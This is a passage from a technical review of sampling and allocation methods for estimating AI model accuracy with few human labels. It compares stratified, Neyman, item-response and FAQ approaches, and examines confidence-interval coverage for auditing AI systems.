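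With 70 labels, the mean squared error was up to 28% lower than for uniform sampling. At the precision levels they tested, the method saved between 15% and 28% of the labels, or 22.9% on average. One set of tests kept the groups and the estimator fixed and changed only the division of labels:

| Division of labels among the groups | Mean squared error, relative to uniform sampling |
|---|---|
| Proportional to size | 91.4% |
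| Equal numbers | 90.9% |
| Approximate Neyman | 83.7% |
| Neyman with the true spreads | 82.8% |

These are averages over five budgets between 50 and 800 labels. About half the improvement came from grouping the questions and half from how the labels were allocated. The difference between the last two rows is too small to interpret. With 100 labels, the approximation appeared to do better than the true Neyman allocation, which suggests that simulation noise can reach several percentage points.

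The approximation is designed to keep sampling rates similar across groups. If the smaller model's answers to the same question agree at an average rate of p in a group, the group's sampling rate is proportional to √(p(1 − p)) + 0.75. The square root is never more than 0.5, so no group's sampling rate is more than 1.67 times another's, apart from rounding. An alternative that gave each question its own sampling probability, with inverse-probability weights, did not beat uniform sampling on any of the four benchmarks. When the smaller model was confident about a question that the larger one got wrong, that answer received a very large weight.

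### Allocating human labels by automatic scores

The trial by Liu, Zou and colleagues is more relevant to an audit because its labels came from people. For the 19 question-answering systems, people had judged whether the cited evidence supported each answer. The trial also used three sets of human preferences between chatbot responses, with 648, 2,870 and 2,017 comparisons. Every item had an automatic score, which the researchers used to divide each pool into ten groups. They used a quarter as many labels as there were items.

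Grouping by score reduced the error a lot on its own. Without the groups, the mean squared error was 7% to 62% higher for the preference data and almost three times as high for one of the question-answering systems. After grouping, even the best possible straight-line correction based on the scores, which requires knowing all the human labels, lowered the error by only 1% to 5.3%.

Giving more labels to the groups that looked most variable had mixed results. With the same groups and estimator, it lowered the error for 13 of the 19 systems, with changes ranging from a 49.5% cut to a 71.7% rise. In the best case, people had given every answer within each of the five lowest-scoring groups the same verdict, so moving labels from those groups to others did not increase the error. In the worst case, the highest-scoring group had scores near 1, but people accepted only 77% of its answers. This method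 cut that group's labels from 25 to 5, which increased its contribution to the variance more than sixfold.

Overconfident scores were the main risk. When the researchers made the predicted probabilities more extreme, the error rose in 26 of 27 cases, and when they made them less extreme, it fell in 20. This may also explain why Liu, Liu and colleagues got steadier gains, since their formula limits how far the sampling rates can differ.

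A pilot could reveal such mistakes, but it uses up labels. Liu, Zou and colleagues spread 50 of the 250 labels evenly over the ten groups, then divided the other 200 either by the automatic scores or by the variability seen in the pilot. The next table shows errors relative to proportional allocation, which is set to 1. Each estimate averages all the labels within each group and weights the groups by size.

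| Division of 250 labels | Systems with lower error | Best relative error | Worst relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All by automatic scores | 13 of 19 | 0.51 | 1.72 |
| 50 evenly, 200 by automatic scores | 17 of 19 | 0.49 | 1.25 |
| 50 evenly, 200 by pilot results | 14 of 19 | 0.52 | 1.97 |

Using the pilot's results did worse than ignoring them, because five labels per group are too few to measure variability. But the 50 evenly spread labels gave every group a minimum, which reduced the worst loss from 72% to 25%. Averaging the two ways of dividing the 200 labels lowered the error further for 17 of the 19 systems, typically by about 7%. On the preference data, it helped in only one of eight cases.

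A lower error for each system did not guarantee a better choice between systems. With 100 labels per system, allocation by scores led to the wrong winner 14.2% of the time, compared with 10.1% for proportional allocation. When two systems share labelled questions, some of their errors cancel when the systems are compared. Under unequal allocation, systems shared fewer labelled questions, and the estimates for the winner and its closest rivals were noisier.

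### Old results and new systems

Methods that learn from past results assume that a question's difficulty stays the same for later systems. The simplest version of this assumption failed badly in the product trial, where She and Lin reused the old verdict for any question whose outcome had been stable over the previous week. When this method skipped about 30% of the questions, the error was 1.54 points, compared with 0.93 for a random sample of similar size. The most aggressive setting ran only 20% of the questions and had an error of 7.4 points, although it still ranked the runs about as well as a random sample did.

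She and Lin applied the fixed question sets for the original agent, without refitting, to 299 runs of agents from five other families. With 200 questions, the fixed sets had an average error of 1.47 points, compared with 1.86 for random samples, and they did better at 11 of 12 budgets. The results varied between families, and for one family the 200-question set ranked the runs less accurately than random samples did. She and Lin tested only the fixed sets this way, so the results don't show whether D-optimal selection would transfer.

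FAQ's trial split the models by date, which makes it a stronger test because all 2,200 test models came after the ones FAQ learned from. But Krumdick and colleagues point out that many models on that leaderboard are variants of a few base models, so the newer ones may closely resemble the older ones. Missing past results reduced FAQ's advantage. It still clearly beat its competitors with as little as 12% of the past results, but with only 0.1% the advantage was small and disappeared at the two largest budgets.

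Krumdick and colleagues split their models at random, so the training set could include models released after the ones being predicted. Their main results therefore don't show how well item parameters estimated from older models would work for a new generation. The method also predicts that a new model will fail any question that every training model failed, which would be a particular problem for much stronger systems. A small check on Sonnet 4.6, a newer reasoning model outside the dataset, found no significant loss of accuracy on 16 tasks.

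Trials have also differed on how many abilities an item response model should include. Krumdick and colleagues found that a single factor explained almost 70% of the variation in their data, but three abilities predicted better than one when they had enough questions. In the product trial, several abilities worked much better than one. Hofmann and colleagues got worse results with several abilities and kept a single ability for each benchmark. An auditor can't assume that an item response model that fits one collection will fit another.

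### Whether the intervals contain the truth

An audit usually has to report an interval as well as an estimate. FAQ's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time, but slightly less often at the smallest budgets. Wu and colleagues also checked coverage for each test model at a budget of 7.5% and found no systematic decline for later releases or for any level of accuracy. FAQ's guarantee doesn't require the predictions to be right, because it depends on the selection probabilities and a large enough sample.

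Known probabilities were not enough in the smaller human-label trial. With 250 labels per system, Liu, Zou and colleagues found the following coverage for intervals that should have been right 95% of the time:

| Division of the last 200 labels | Coverage across the 19 systems |
|---|---|
| By automatic scores | 93.8% to 95.1% |
| Average of scores and pilot results | 88.1% to 93.5% |
| By pilot results | 75.2% to 91.2% |

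Some of the shortfall came from bias that arises when a group's pilot results determine how many more labels it gets. An unbiased estimator raised coverage only to between 85% and 93%. Its variance estimates were right on average, but only because a few very large ones offset many small ones, and the typical estimate was 55% to 75% of the true variance. When the researchers substituted the true variance, coverage rose to about 95%.

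Even with a fixed allocation, intervals can miss the true value too often when some groups get very few labels. When 100 labels were allocated by score for the system whose high scores were misleading, the intervals contained the true value only 85.5% of the time.

The trials of V-optimal and D-optimal selection measured average error but did not test intervals for the estimated scores. Mandujano Reyes calculated the uncertainty in each model's ability and checked the predictions against answers held out from the fit. The checks came out well only after he treated each question's discrimination (how sharply it separates strong from weak models) as known. By those estimates, only 2 of the 66 pairs of language models differed clearly in ability, even though the dataset had more than 29,000 questions.

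### Comparisons still missing

None of these studies compares D- or A-optimal selection with stratified sampling on human-labelled safety failures. The product trial tested D-optimality, but it used an automated grader and compared the design with a random sample that could not use the model. The human-label trial gave every selection rule a suitable estimator, but all its rules drew items at random, and its labels concerned evidence and preferences. Neither trial included a minimax design.

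The studies also don't compare V-optimal selection with FAQ. Both learn from a table of past results, so researchers could test them on the same data, with the same target and equally good predictions for random questions. That would show whether giving up known selection probabilities improves precision.

These trials mostly measured general accuracy, evidence support or preferences, and none focused on rare failures, with rates of a few per cent. The allocation and interval problems in the human-label trial would probably be worse at such low rates.

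Item response methods also need several systems to have attempted the same items. A benchmark provides this, but each logged response comes from only one system. An auditor could run the logged prompts through earlier versions, but someone would have to judge those responses too. Without those judgments, the auditor has to predict failures from features such as topic and risk score, which these trials of D- and V-optimal selection did not include.

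A direct trial would need a pool in which people had judged every response. A pool of 10,000 responses would require more than 30 times as many labels as a 300-label audit.
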